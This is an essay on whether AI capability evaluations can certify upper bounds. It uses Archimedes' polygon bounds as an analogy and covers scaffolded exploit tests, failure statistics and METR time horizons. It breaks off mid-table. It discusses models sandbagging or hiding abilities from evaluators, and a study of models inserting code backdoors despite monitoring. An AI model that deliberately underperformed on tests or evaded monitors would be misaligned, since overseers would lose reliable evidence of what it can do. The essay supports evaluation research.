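# Upper and lower bounds on what an AI model can do: can an evaluation certify both?

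## Archimedes' two polygons and why a failed test is not a ceiling

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. A tester gives the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or answering questions about laboratory work, and scores the results. When the tasks concern dangerous abilities, the most important result is often negative, for example that the model cannot break into a defended computer network on its own. Developers use such results in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a premise these arguments often rest on: a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot do harm with it.

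A pass gives a lower bound, a level of performance that the model has reached and so can reach. The negative result needs an upper bound, or ceiling, a level the model does not exceed, and it is much less clear that testing can supply one. Geometry has a famous case with both bounds, and the reasons they exist there help show what is missing for AI.

### Trapping a disk

Suppose we don't know the area of a disk of radius 1. If we draw a regular hexagon inside it, with its corners on the circle, the disk's area is at least the hexagon's. If we draw a second hexagon around the disk, with its sides touching the circle, the disk's area is at most that hexagon's.

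Both areas are easy to compute. Lines from the centre cut an n-sided regular polygon into n equal triangles. In the inner polygon each triangle has two sides of length 1 that meet at an angle of 2π/n, so its area is ½ sin(2π/n). In the outer polygon each triangle has height 1 and base 2 tan(π/n), so its area is tan(π/n). This gives

inner area = (n/2) sin(2π/n)

outer area = n tan(π/n)

The π in these formulas is only a way of writing an angle. The angle 2π/n can also be written as 360°/n, so using the formulas to calculate π is not circular.

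| Sides | Inner area | Outer area | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.598 | 3.464 | 0.866 |
| 12 | 3.000 | 3.215 | 0.215 |
| 24 | 3.106 | 3.160 | 0.054 |
| 48 | 3.1326 | 3.1461 | 0.013 |
| 96 | 3.1394 | 3.1427 | 0.003 |

The true area, 3.14159..., lies in every one of these intervals, and each doubling of the sides cuts the gap to roughly a quarter.

In *Measurement of a Circle*, Archimedes used polygons of this kind to prove that the disk has the same area as a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides equal the radius and the circumference. Suppose the disk were larger than the triangle. Then an inner polygon with enough sides would fall short of the disk's area by less than the difference, so it would also be larger than the triangle. But the polygon's perimeter is shorter than the circumference, and the distance from its centre to a side is shorter than the radius, so the polygon must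 be smaller than the triangle, a contradiction. The same kind of argument with outer polygons shows that the disk can't be smaller than the triangle. Heath (1921), in *A History of Greek Mathematics and Astronomy*, remarks that Eudoxus, whose method Archimedes developed, apparently approached his figures only from below.

Archimedes' famous bounds on π come from a separate calculation in the same work, using perimeters instead of areas. From polygons with 96 sides, he concluded that π lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7, or about 3.1408 and 3.1429. The exact perimeters would have given a slightly narrower interval, 3.1410 to 3.1427, but he had to approximate square roots by hand. He always approximated in the direction that widened the interval, so his errors could not push π outside it. For √3, he used 265/153, which is slightly too small, for the outer polygon and 1351/780, which is slightly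 too large, for the inner one.

Three facts make the area argument a proof:

1. The inner polygon lies inside the disk.
2. The outer polygon provably contains the disk. Each of its sides lies on a line that touches the circle and leaves the whole disk on one side, so nobody has to check the disk point by point.
3. The gap shrinks to zero. The inner area divided by the outer area equals cos²(π/n), which tends to 1 as n grows.

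An outer figure is worth having even when the gap stays wide. A square drawn around the disk proves that the area is at most 4, which is crude and true. Without containment there is no ceiling at all, however steady the numbers look. The inner areas for 48 and 96 sides differ by less than 0.007, yet a list of inner areas that is levelling off does not by itself give a figure that the disk cannot exceed. (The Chinese mathematician Liu Hui did get an outer bound out of inner polygons in the third century, with the help of an extra piece of geometry.)

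Archimedes' argument applies to AI only by analogy, because a disk has a complete definition from which its properties follow, and nobody has a comparable description of what a trained model can do. The three facts still suggest questions to ask about any method meant to produce a bound. Did the model really do the task, and by permitted means? What argument covers the approaches nobody tried? Does further work bring the two bounds closer together? Most of the difficulty is in the second question.

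### Capability as a maximum

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. On their own, the weights only turn an input into an output. How well the model performs depends a great deal on how people use it. They can reword the request or let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. They can give it more inference compute, the computation it uses while working on a task, or let it try many times and keep the best attempt. They can also build a scaffold, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as additional software that helps a model perform certain tasks. A simple scaffold might supply a calculator. An elaborate one gives the model tools and a memory, and runs it in a loop so that it can act, look at the result and act again. Finally, people can change the weights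 themselves by fine-tuning the model, which means training the finished model further on chosen data or rewards.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as ranging from carefully crafted prompts to external tool access.

It follows that "what the model can do" has no single value until somebody states which methods count. Let E be a declared set of methods and B a declared budget, and write s(M, e) for the score that model M gets with method e. Then

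capability of M = the maximum of s(M, e) over all e in E that cost no more than B

Whether a fine-tuned copy still counts as "the model" is then a matter of whether E includes fine-tuning.

It follows from the definition that a lower bound is easier to establish than an upper bound. If a single method in E scores 0.7, the maximum is at least 0.7, however badly later methods do. If a thousand methods all score 0.1 or less, we know only that the maximum is at least the best of those scores. Showing that it is at most 0.1 requires ruling out a higher score for every method in E, and E is usually enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible prompts of 100 words alone. When E holds only a few methods, testers can try them all and establish a real ceiling for that fixed protocol, but this may be of little use to anyone worried about a different protocol. In *When Can We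 Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find the same asymmetry in practice, where current evaluations readily show that a model can do something but rarely give statistically rigorous evidence that it cannot.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, defined almost exactly this maximum and then searched for it. They had stronger models build scaffolds for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The tasks came from four benchmarks on reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. Each builder could see 195 sample questions, and the researchers then scored the finished scaffold on a hidden set of 3,900. The small model averaged 0.49 alone and 0.91 with the best scaffold. The score of 0.49 was therefore a correct lower bound but a very bad estimate of the ceiling, and 0.91 is only the best result among the scaffolds those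 builders produced.

It is fair to question whether the improved performance still reflects the small model's capability, since much of the gain came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary program code. On one of the four benchmarks, the best builders found rules that more or less solved the questions. For a certifier, whether the model can do the task alone matters less than the threat being considered. Someone who misuses a model benefits from the model and the code together, so a ceiling meant to cover misuse has to allow for such scaffolds. A ceiling on the unaided model is also a legitimate claim, provided the certifier states that limit.

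The term "upper bound" can mislead because papers in this field use it in different senses. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses it for the best performance that people can get agents to show. In this report's terms, that is a lower bound, raised as high as the testers could get it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that produces a true upper bound on a model's score in a particular deployment. The ceiling is then part of the definition, and the evaluator still has to justify it.

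### From 5% to 100% with the same model

The best-known example of a failed ceiling dates from 2024 and comes from CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark that included tests on buffer overflows. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than it can hold, so the excess overwrites adjacent memory. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with one string of input that would exploit the flaw. It could not reason in writing or run anything. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 0.05 on average. "CyberSecEval 2" concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

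Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the set-up was unrealistically hard, since human experts form a guess, try it and correct it. They built a scaffold called Naptime with a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on whether an attack had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. They also reran the original prompt to compare both methods on the same tests.

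| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% and then 100% was in its average score, which includes partial credit, though people usually retell it as the share of vulnerabilities the model exploited. The correction makes the example stronger, because the original prompt produced only partial solutions in the rerun, and Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off around 0.50 however many attempts they added. A careful tester could have added attempts until the score levelled off, then reported a ceiling of about 0.50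 for a model that scored 1.00 with a debugger.

Among the weaker models, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached only 0.26 in 20 attempts with the new scaffold. Its score rose as high as 0.72 when the researchers added one sentence to the prompt telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it, so 0.26 was not its limit. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to gain from the same sentence.

Lower bounds need some care too. On a second group of tests, about more advanced memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime in 20 attempts. The researchers then noticed that many of the programs contained an unintended shortcut, a check that crashed the program on almost any odd input. When they removed it, the score fell to 0.55. The model had produced the original crashes, but some of them were not evidence of the skill being tested. The 0.76 was therefore not a valid lower bound on that skill, just as the area of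 a polygon that extends partly outside a disk is not a valid lower bound on the disk's area.

All four models are long obsolete, but newer ones still depend on their scaffolds. Starace (2026) predicted in advance that this dependence would be weaker in newer models, but his results in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* went against the prediction. He ran five recent models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart on the harder of the two levels he used. That gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if they count as failures. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so not all of the difference comes from how the scaffolds organise the work. Still, the most capable model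 in the Anthropic family gained the most from the more structured scaffolds at the harder level.

### The case against ceilings

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the Naptime result to illustrate a general limit. They argue that a success shows conclusively that a capability is present, but a failure could mean either that the capability is absent or that the testers did not find the method that brings it out. They see no principled way to tell which, because nobody knows how to recognise that elicitation has reached its best. Better scaffolds, further training or new ways of interacting with the model may later turn the failure into a success. They add that models can learn from material in the prompt, so a model that is partly competent at each component of a dangerous task, or that narrowly fails at every one, might pick up the missing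 pieces while it works. They conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, and that more thorough testing will not remove the problem as long as people measure capability by observed behaviour.

The logical part of this seems right, and it just restates the point about the maximum. The further claim that failures are not strong evidence holds to a degree that depends on the search. Twenty failures with one bad prompt are very weak evidence that a model can't do a task. Failures across many good scaffolds, by a skilled team that was trying hard, are stronger evidence, though they still do not establish an upper bound.

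For some years people used failures as rough ceilings anyway, because the hardest benchmarks included many tasks that no model could do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes the end of that period. By early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen of the tasks that METR, an independent evaluator, uses to measure time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. That limit accounts for chance in the test results, but not for what the model might do with a scaffold the testers didn't build.

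A sensible response is to publish a score as a lower bound and describe the elicitation behind it, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) asks model providers to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, goes further and treats a capability claim that omits its elicitation method as a claim only about a test configuration.

A model may also fail a test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Mahran (2026) considers this case in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, where he calls it a commonplace that tests bound capability only from below. His theory describes an evaluator or a model by the pairs of inputs it can tell apart. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart has to answer both in the same way, and an evaluator who sees the difference will catch it. A model that draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and more, can ignore the extra ones and answer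 as a weaker model would. If the imitation is exact, no test of behaviour can expose it, however hard the evaluator presses the model. Mahran concludes that a safety case which argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperates.

The theorem concerns only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for success at a task. It also assumes that the model can work out the imitation. It therefore shows that behavioural tests cannot rule out perfect concealment, but not whether any actual model could achieve it.

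### Where the argument gives way

Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluations can, in principle, bound misuse by humans if the evaluators are better than the attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities and at spotting ways to use them. For this purpose, the evaluators need to find only what attackers could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do.

Containment then no longer requires evaluators to account for every possible method. Their best score only has to be at least as high as the best score attackers could obtain. Evidence for this can come from comparing the two sides' skill, staff, money and access to the model. Evaluators may have a version of the model without safety training, and permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task, while attackers have only the public product. Deliberate failure by the model also matters less, since an ability it hides from everyone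 is of no use to an attacker, but it matters again if the model fails only when it recognises a test. The concession does not apply to an AI system acting on its own account, because such a system might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

The conditions are demanding, and Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet them. If someone steals or publishes the weights, attackers can fine-tune the model too, and evaluators lose most of their advantage. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state's intelligence service, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to estimate. CyberSecEval 2 shows how badly the comparison can go wrong. Both the team behind it and the two people at Project Zero who came after them were competent researchers with ordinary access to GPT-4 Turbo. If the second team had been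 attackers, a ceiling of 0.05 would have been twenty times too low.

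## Writing down exactly what the ceiling covers

"The model cannot break into a company's network" may mean that the model failed a certain test, that a certain group of criminals could not get it to succeed, or that nobody ever could. Each reading is an upper bound on the maximum defined in the previous section, but with a different set of methods E and a different budget B.

### One sentence, three ceilings

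A bound for a fixed protocol covers only the testers' procedure, with its particular scaffold, token limit and tools. Enough repeated runs can establish it to within statistical error, and it is useful for comparing models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models comply with the EU's AI Act. It lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a new model that scores no higher than an accepted reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. These extra conditions matter because a new model could match the old one on a benchmark and still gain far more from a good scaffold.

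A bound for a named actor covers everything that a specified person or group could get from the model with stated skill, money, time and access. It needs both test results and an argument that the testers could get at least as much from the model as the actor could. It can support a decision to offer the model to the public only with respect to that actor, because it doesn't cover stronger ones. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively and still could not confidently rule out that it would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. A ceiling for a lone amateur could still be sound.

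For a bound that covers any method, E includes every technique, even those nobody has invented yet. Establishing such a bound would take a proof about the model, or a demonstration that the model lacks something every possible method requires. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A certifier would most want this kind of bound before an irreversible decision.

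If the actor is able to run the testers' protocol, then

capability under the protocol ≤ capability for the actor ≤ capability under any method

A ceiling on any quantity in this line also applies to everything to its left, but not to anything to its right. Many overstated safety claims come from treating a number for a quantity at the left end as if it were for one further to the right.

### Clymer's four steps

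In a Redwood Research post, Clymer defines a capability evaluation as a source of upper bounds and divides the work into four steps. One of his examples is a study of models that might put backdoors (hidden flaws that let someone in later) into a company's code.

1. **Choose a risk measure.** This is a number for the harm itself. In the example it is proportional to the number of backdoors that a model inserts over a deployment.
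2. **Build a proxy task.** The researchers wrote software problems on which a model tries to insert backdoors despite safeguards such as monitoring.
3. **Elicit.** A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, prompted models to carry out promising attacks.
4. **Extrapolate.** The researchers used statistics and game theory to turn the results into a conservative estimate for a real deployment.

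The proxy should resemble the dangerous task or contain easier parts of it, which is harder to arrange than it looks. A practice network with nobody defending it is easier to break into than a real one, so this difference can only make the ceiling too high, which is the safe direction. But if the network also has no employees who might give away a password, it is harder to break into in that respect, and a model's failure there could put the ceiling too low.

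During elicitation, the developer can't test with the real attacker, so it uses a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, which Clymer calls a bounding adversary. The right stand-in depends on where the danger comes from.

When the danger is a person who prompts, scaffolds or fine-tunes the model for harm, a red team can be the stand-in. Both are people working on the same model, so the comparison depends on their labour and skill. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. He expects the contractors to outnumber all such terrorists, and each contractor to be more skilled.

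When the danger is the model's own behaviour, something it meets in deployment might bring out an ability it never showed in testing. Comparing people does not help here, as Barnett and Thiergart also recognised. The stand-in has to be a version of the model that behaves as dangerously as the real one might, and the developer has to address every reason the model could have underperformed. It might be sandbagging, still avoiding harmful tasks after training meant to make it help with everything, or imitating how a human would do the task when it has a better way of its own.

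Even for human attackers, comparing labour and skill does not give the guarantee that containment gave Archimedes. A better team will usually find better methods, but a weaker searcher can get lucky. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. Asking in Morse code takes very little skill. Testers with a copy of the model that never refuses would not need that trick, but someone could stumble on a good scaffold in the same way. A ceiling for "any lone amateur" therefore has to allow for the luckiest of many amateurs.

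Clymer restricts his argument to stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment stay the same. A red team can stand in for terrorists who use today's scaffolds, but not for the whole machine-learning research community, whose next discovery might make the same model much more dangerous. He proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of short unchanging ones and repeating the evaluation as methods improve. The red team can read the same published research as the terrorists, so it should keep pace with them. This works only if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still act on a bad result.

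### Who is the attacker?

A comparison with an attacker requires a description of that attacker, and developers' descriptions vary widely. Zhang collected them from the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Magic, which develops AI for programming, describes a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computation. Others write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" and give no figures. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks.

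Under Microsoft's policy, the resources applied to elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this part of the policy 75% and called for more detail on what the actors' resources are. If a developer uses fewer resources than the attacker and extrapolates from the result, the ceiling is an estimate whose quality depends on the extrapolation.

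Developers who sign the European Commission's code must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors. The code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Its glossary, in connection with security threats, defines a group of hackers as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Ten testers working for 20 days provide 200 days of labour, while ten hackers working for three months provide about 650. Better access may make up the difference, since the code provides for giving testers the model version with the fewest safeguards, but someone has to make that case.

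*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, defines its scope more clearly than most. It assumes an attacker with general scientific literacy and repeated access to a commercial model, but no expertise in the field and no laboratory. The prompts draw on material chosen by experts, so they should be better than those the attacker would write, which is a reasonable argument that the bound is conservative. However, the scope excludes models that act autonomously over long periods. Non-experts can now buy access to such models, so the bound covers only those who stick to conversation.

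### When anyone can download the weights

If users can reach a model only through its developer's servers, E contains prompts, scaffolds and whatever fine-tuning the developer offers. The developer can filter requests, watch for misuse, limit usage and close accounts. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies and, as Zhang explains, users can remove the outside filters and monitoring, train away the model's refusals and add harmful abilities, all in private.

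Attackers who lack the money or skill for some of these methods can still download a model that another group has fine-tuned and published. Zhang puts the cost of a dedicated computing cluster for fine-tuning between $50,000 and $1 million, and that of large-scale malicious fine-tuning between $1 million and $10 million, but only one group has to pay it. A ceiling for an amateur with a public model must therefore cover fine-tuning by anyone willing to share the result, and the amateur's own skill and money no longer limit E very much.

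A developer cannot withdraw a public model, even if re-testing later shows that it has become more dangerous. The original claim therefore has to hold for as long as copies remain in use, including against methods that appear after it was made, so a bound for a named actor comes close to being a bound for any method.

### How often papers leave the conditions out

In the *Frontier Lag* audit, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how much academic papers disclose about their tests. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that tested a named model on an applied task, which left 18,574. They could also process the full text of 4,766 of these. They checked the automated reading against a reference set of 231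 papers that two people had coded.

Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether it was on. About 72% of full texts described the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools disclosed tool use. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied, and 18.4% gave the date of the test. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

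The models were also often out of date. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the median paper's best model scored 10.45 points below the strongest one available at the time of testing. That gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Its size is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

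The audit did not rerun any tests, so it cannot show how many conclusions better elicitation would change. A paper may also have used good methods without describing them. The audited papers are academic work on subjects such as medicine, law and programming, so the percentages don't carry over to developers' own reports on dangerous capabilities. Still, a reader who sees "AI cannot do X" in an abstract often cannot find out which protocol the claim covers.

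### A network intrusion claim, written out

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that includes the exact model version, test date, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, prompting and number of runs. This would describe a test well, but a ceiling for a named actor also needs terms that a test description wouldn't include, such as the attacker's budget and the date when the claim expires.

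Zhang describes a suitable attacker, a group of five criminals who can build software around a model but know little about their target. They have between $50,000 and $1 million, and between a day and a week. Using the top of both ranges, we could restate "the model cannot carry out a network intrusion" as the following claim. The figures are illustrative.

| Term | What the claim states |
|---|---|
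| Model | One exact version, available only through the developer's servers |
| Task | Starting from the internet with no password, gain administrator control of a mid-sized company's monitored and fully updated network |
| Actor | Five criminals who choose targets, build scaffolds and restart failed runs, but leave the technical steps of the intrusion to the model |
| Money and time | $1 million and one week |
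| Tokens | 100 billion in total, at an assumed average price of $10 per million |
| Attempts | Up to 1,000, each on a different network |
| Tools | A command line, a web browser, and any hacking tool or scaffold on public or commercial offer at the test date |
| Training access | No fine-tuning and no access to the weights |
| Success rate | At most a 5% chance that one or more of the 1,000 attempts succeeds |
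| Confidence | 95% |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or at once if the weights leak or the developer starts to offer fine-tuning |

The claim limits only what the model does for the five. Criminals already break into networks without AI, so a ceiling on what the five could achieve with the model would be false from the start. A certifier worried about a model that only speeds up skilled intruders needs a different risk measure, such as the time it saves them.

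The group could also split the token budget in different ways, such as 1,000 attempts of 100 million tokens each or 100 attempts of a billion each. Testers who try only one split have not covered the other.

The success rate is where a vague claim does most damage, because a rate per attempt says little until somebody states the number of attempts. Zhang asks whether testers should report pass@5 or pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 5 or 100 attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

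1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, this gives about 5% for 5 attempts, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' disclosures, includes pass@5 results among its examples. Five attempts may be a suitable test for an attacker who gets few chances, but they are weak evidence about a group that can try a thousand networks.

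To keep the chance of success across the whole campaign at or below 5%, the model must succeed in no more than about 1 attempt in 19,500. The 95% confidence accounts for chance in the test runs, but not for scaffolds that the testers missed. Even if chance were the only source of error, a few hundred failures in a row would be far too few to establish a rate that low.

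## Turning counted failures into an upper limit

Suppose a model attempts a task 60 times and fails every time. Its observed success rate is zero, but a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would usually fail all 60 too. The 60 failures rule out only success rates high enough that at least one success would have been very likely, and the cut-off can be calculated.

### The limit after n failures

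Let p be the unknown chance that the model succeeds on one attempt, and suppose for now that the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. To find the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%, we solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 60 this gives 4.87%, or about 4.9%. If the true rate were any higher, 60 failures in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call 4.9% a 95% upper confidence limit. The 95% describes the method rather than this particular model, because testers who always use the formula will set the limit below the true rate at most one time in twenty.

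The shortcut 3/n is easier to remember. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives −ln(1 − p) = 2.996/n. Since −ln(1 − p) is always slightly larger than p, the exact limit is slightly smaller than 2.996/n. The shortcut therefore always overestimates the limit, which is the safe direction. For 60 failures it gives 5%.

A single success among the 60 attempts would raise the exact limit to 7.7%, so one wrongly scored attempt makes a real difference.

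### From one attempt to a hundred

Attackers can usually try more than once. Putting the limit from n failures into the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives

limit over k attempts = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

| Failures in a row | Limit per attempt | Shortcut 3/n | Limit over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 95% |
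| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.051% | 0.051% | 5% |

Sixty failures in a row don't rule out that a model is almost certain to succeed at least once in the next 100 attempts. When the number of further attempts (k) equals the number of failures (n), the upper limit on the chance of at least one success is always 95%, so a run of failures is very weak evidence about an equally long run of further attempts.

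To bring the limit over k attempts down to 5%, testers need about

n = k × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4 × k

failures and no success. For 100 attempts that is about 5,840. For the 1,000 attempts in the network intrusion claim it is about 58,400. Each attempt in that claim uses 100 million tokens, at an assumed cost of $1,000, so the testers would spend about $58 million to certify a ceiling against criminals who spend $1 million. The ratio stays the same however many attempts the attackers make.

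Testers could instead run 59 complete campaigns of 1,000 attempts and count each campaign as one trial. This takes about as much testing but doesn't require the attempts within a campaign to be independent, so it would be the better design against attackers who learn from one attempt and change the next.

### When 60 failures are worth fewer

Testers often reach 60 attempts by running ten tasks six times each. If the model always fails a task that it has failed once, the 60 failures count as only ten, and the upper limit is 25.9% rather than 4.9%.

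Real models fall between the extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A standard approximation for the number of independent attempts that such data are worth is

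effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third, ρ is about 0.67. Sixty failures with that correlation would be worth about 14 independent ones, and the limit would be about 19%. The value of ρ has to come from somewhere else, because an unbroken run of failures contains no information about how strongly the runs are correlated.

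Tasks can also be related. Ten programs with variants of the same flaw test one skill ten times, so a model that lacks the skill will fail all of them. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families. When fitting its results, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as four tasks.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. Repeated runs of one task are the right evidence for a claim about that task. But a claim about network intrusions in general needs runs on many different networks, and repeated runs on a few are a poor substitute.

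Correlation between attempts helps the defender in one respect. If the model can never break into a particular target, repeating the same approach there gains the attacker nothing, so 1 − (1 − p)^k overstates the chance of success. The formula does apply to an attacker who tries a new target each time.

Even with perfect independence, the limit applies only to a fixed protocol and the population the tasks came from. Testers rarely have a random sample of any real population of targets. They choose tasks they can build safely and score automatically, while attackers look for the weakest target they can find. A new scaffold also changes p, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo, and no number of failures with the old set-up would have revealed that.

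### Fitting success against task length

Counting failures on one kind of task ignores how the model does on easier tasks. If its success rate falls steadily as tasks get harder, testers can estimate the difficulty at which the rate becomes low without running thousands of attempts at the hardest level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon for this purpose.

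METR's procedure has three steps.

1. **Time the tasks.** Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt them, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. If METR has no usable human time, it relies on an estimate.
2. **Run the model.** The model works inside a scaffold, usually six to eight times per task, up to a limit on time and tokens. (A larger token budget can raise the results.) Each run counts as a pass or a fail.
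3. **Fit a curve.** METR assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of the task length rises.

Written out, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task length, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h the chance is one half. Rearranging gives the length at which the model succeeds with probability p:

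t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the corrected fit puts the 50% horizon at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. These imply that β is about 0.6, which makes the curve shallow. At 24 hours, twice the 50% horizon, the predicted success rate is still 40%.

A time horizon is therefore a poor upper limit if even occasional success is a concern. The same curve doesn't fall to a 5% success rate until tasks take more than 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks. No task in the suite is longer than about 30 hours, so that figure is extrapolated from the assumed shape of the curve.

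### Why the upper end depends on long tasks

METR gets its confidence intervals by resampling its results. It randomly draws task families, then tasks, then attempts, and refits the curve to the new sample. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

A strong model passes many short and medium tasks, which limits how low the interval can extend. Only failures on long tasks can limit how high it extends. When a resample leaves out most of these failures, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length. If a model passed every task, no finite time horizon would fit best.

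In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, rose slightly, from 4.8 hours to 5.3, but the upper end of its interval fell from 21 hours to 12, or from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Adding long tasks narrowed the interval even though people had timed only five of the 31, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

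The next model undid most of that gain. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, and Aigazine reported the interval as six to nearly 98 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. A penalty term had been making all the curves slightly too shallow, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks for strong models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Some accounts put the upper end at 60 hours, but METR's log records no separate correction that would explain the difference.

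Even the corrected estimate depended on very few tasks. Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval widens when models master its tasks, whereas scores on ordinary benchmarks bunch together near the maximum.

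METR's next estimate, on 8 May, was for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It was at least 16 hours, a length that only five of the 228 tasks reach, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. On the same day METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The upper end of the interval is lower than the 66 hours for Opus 4.6, although the estimate is higher, so neither figure should be read as a limit on what the model can do. The useful result for Mythos Preview is the estimate of at least 16 hours.

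| Model | Published | Estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
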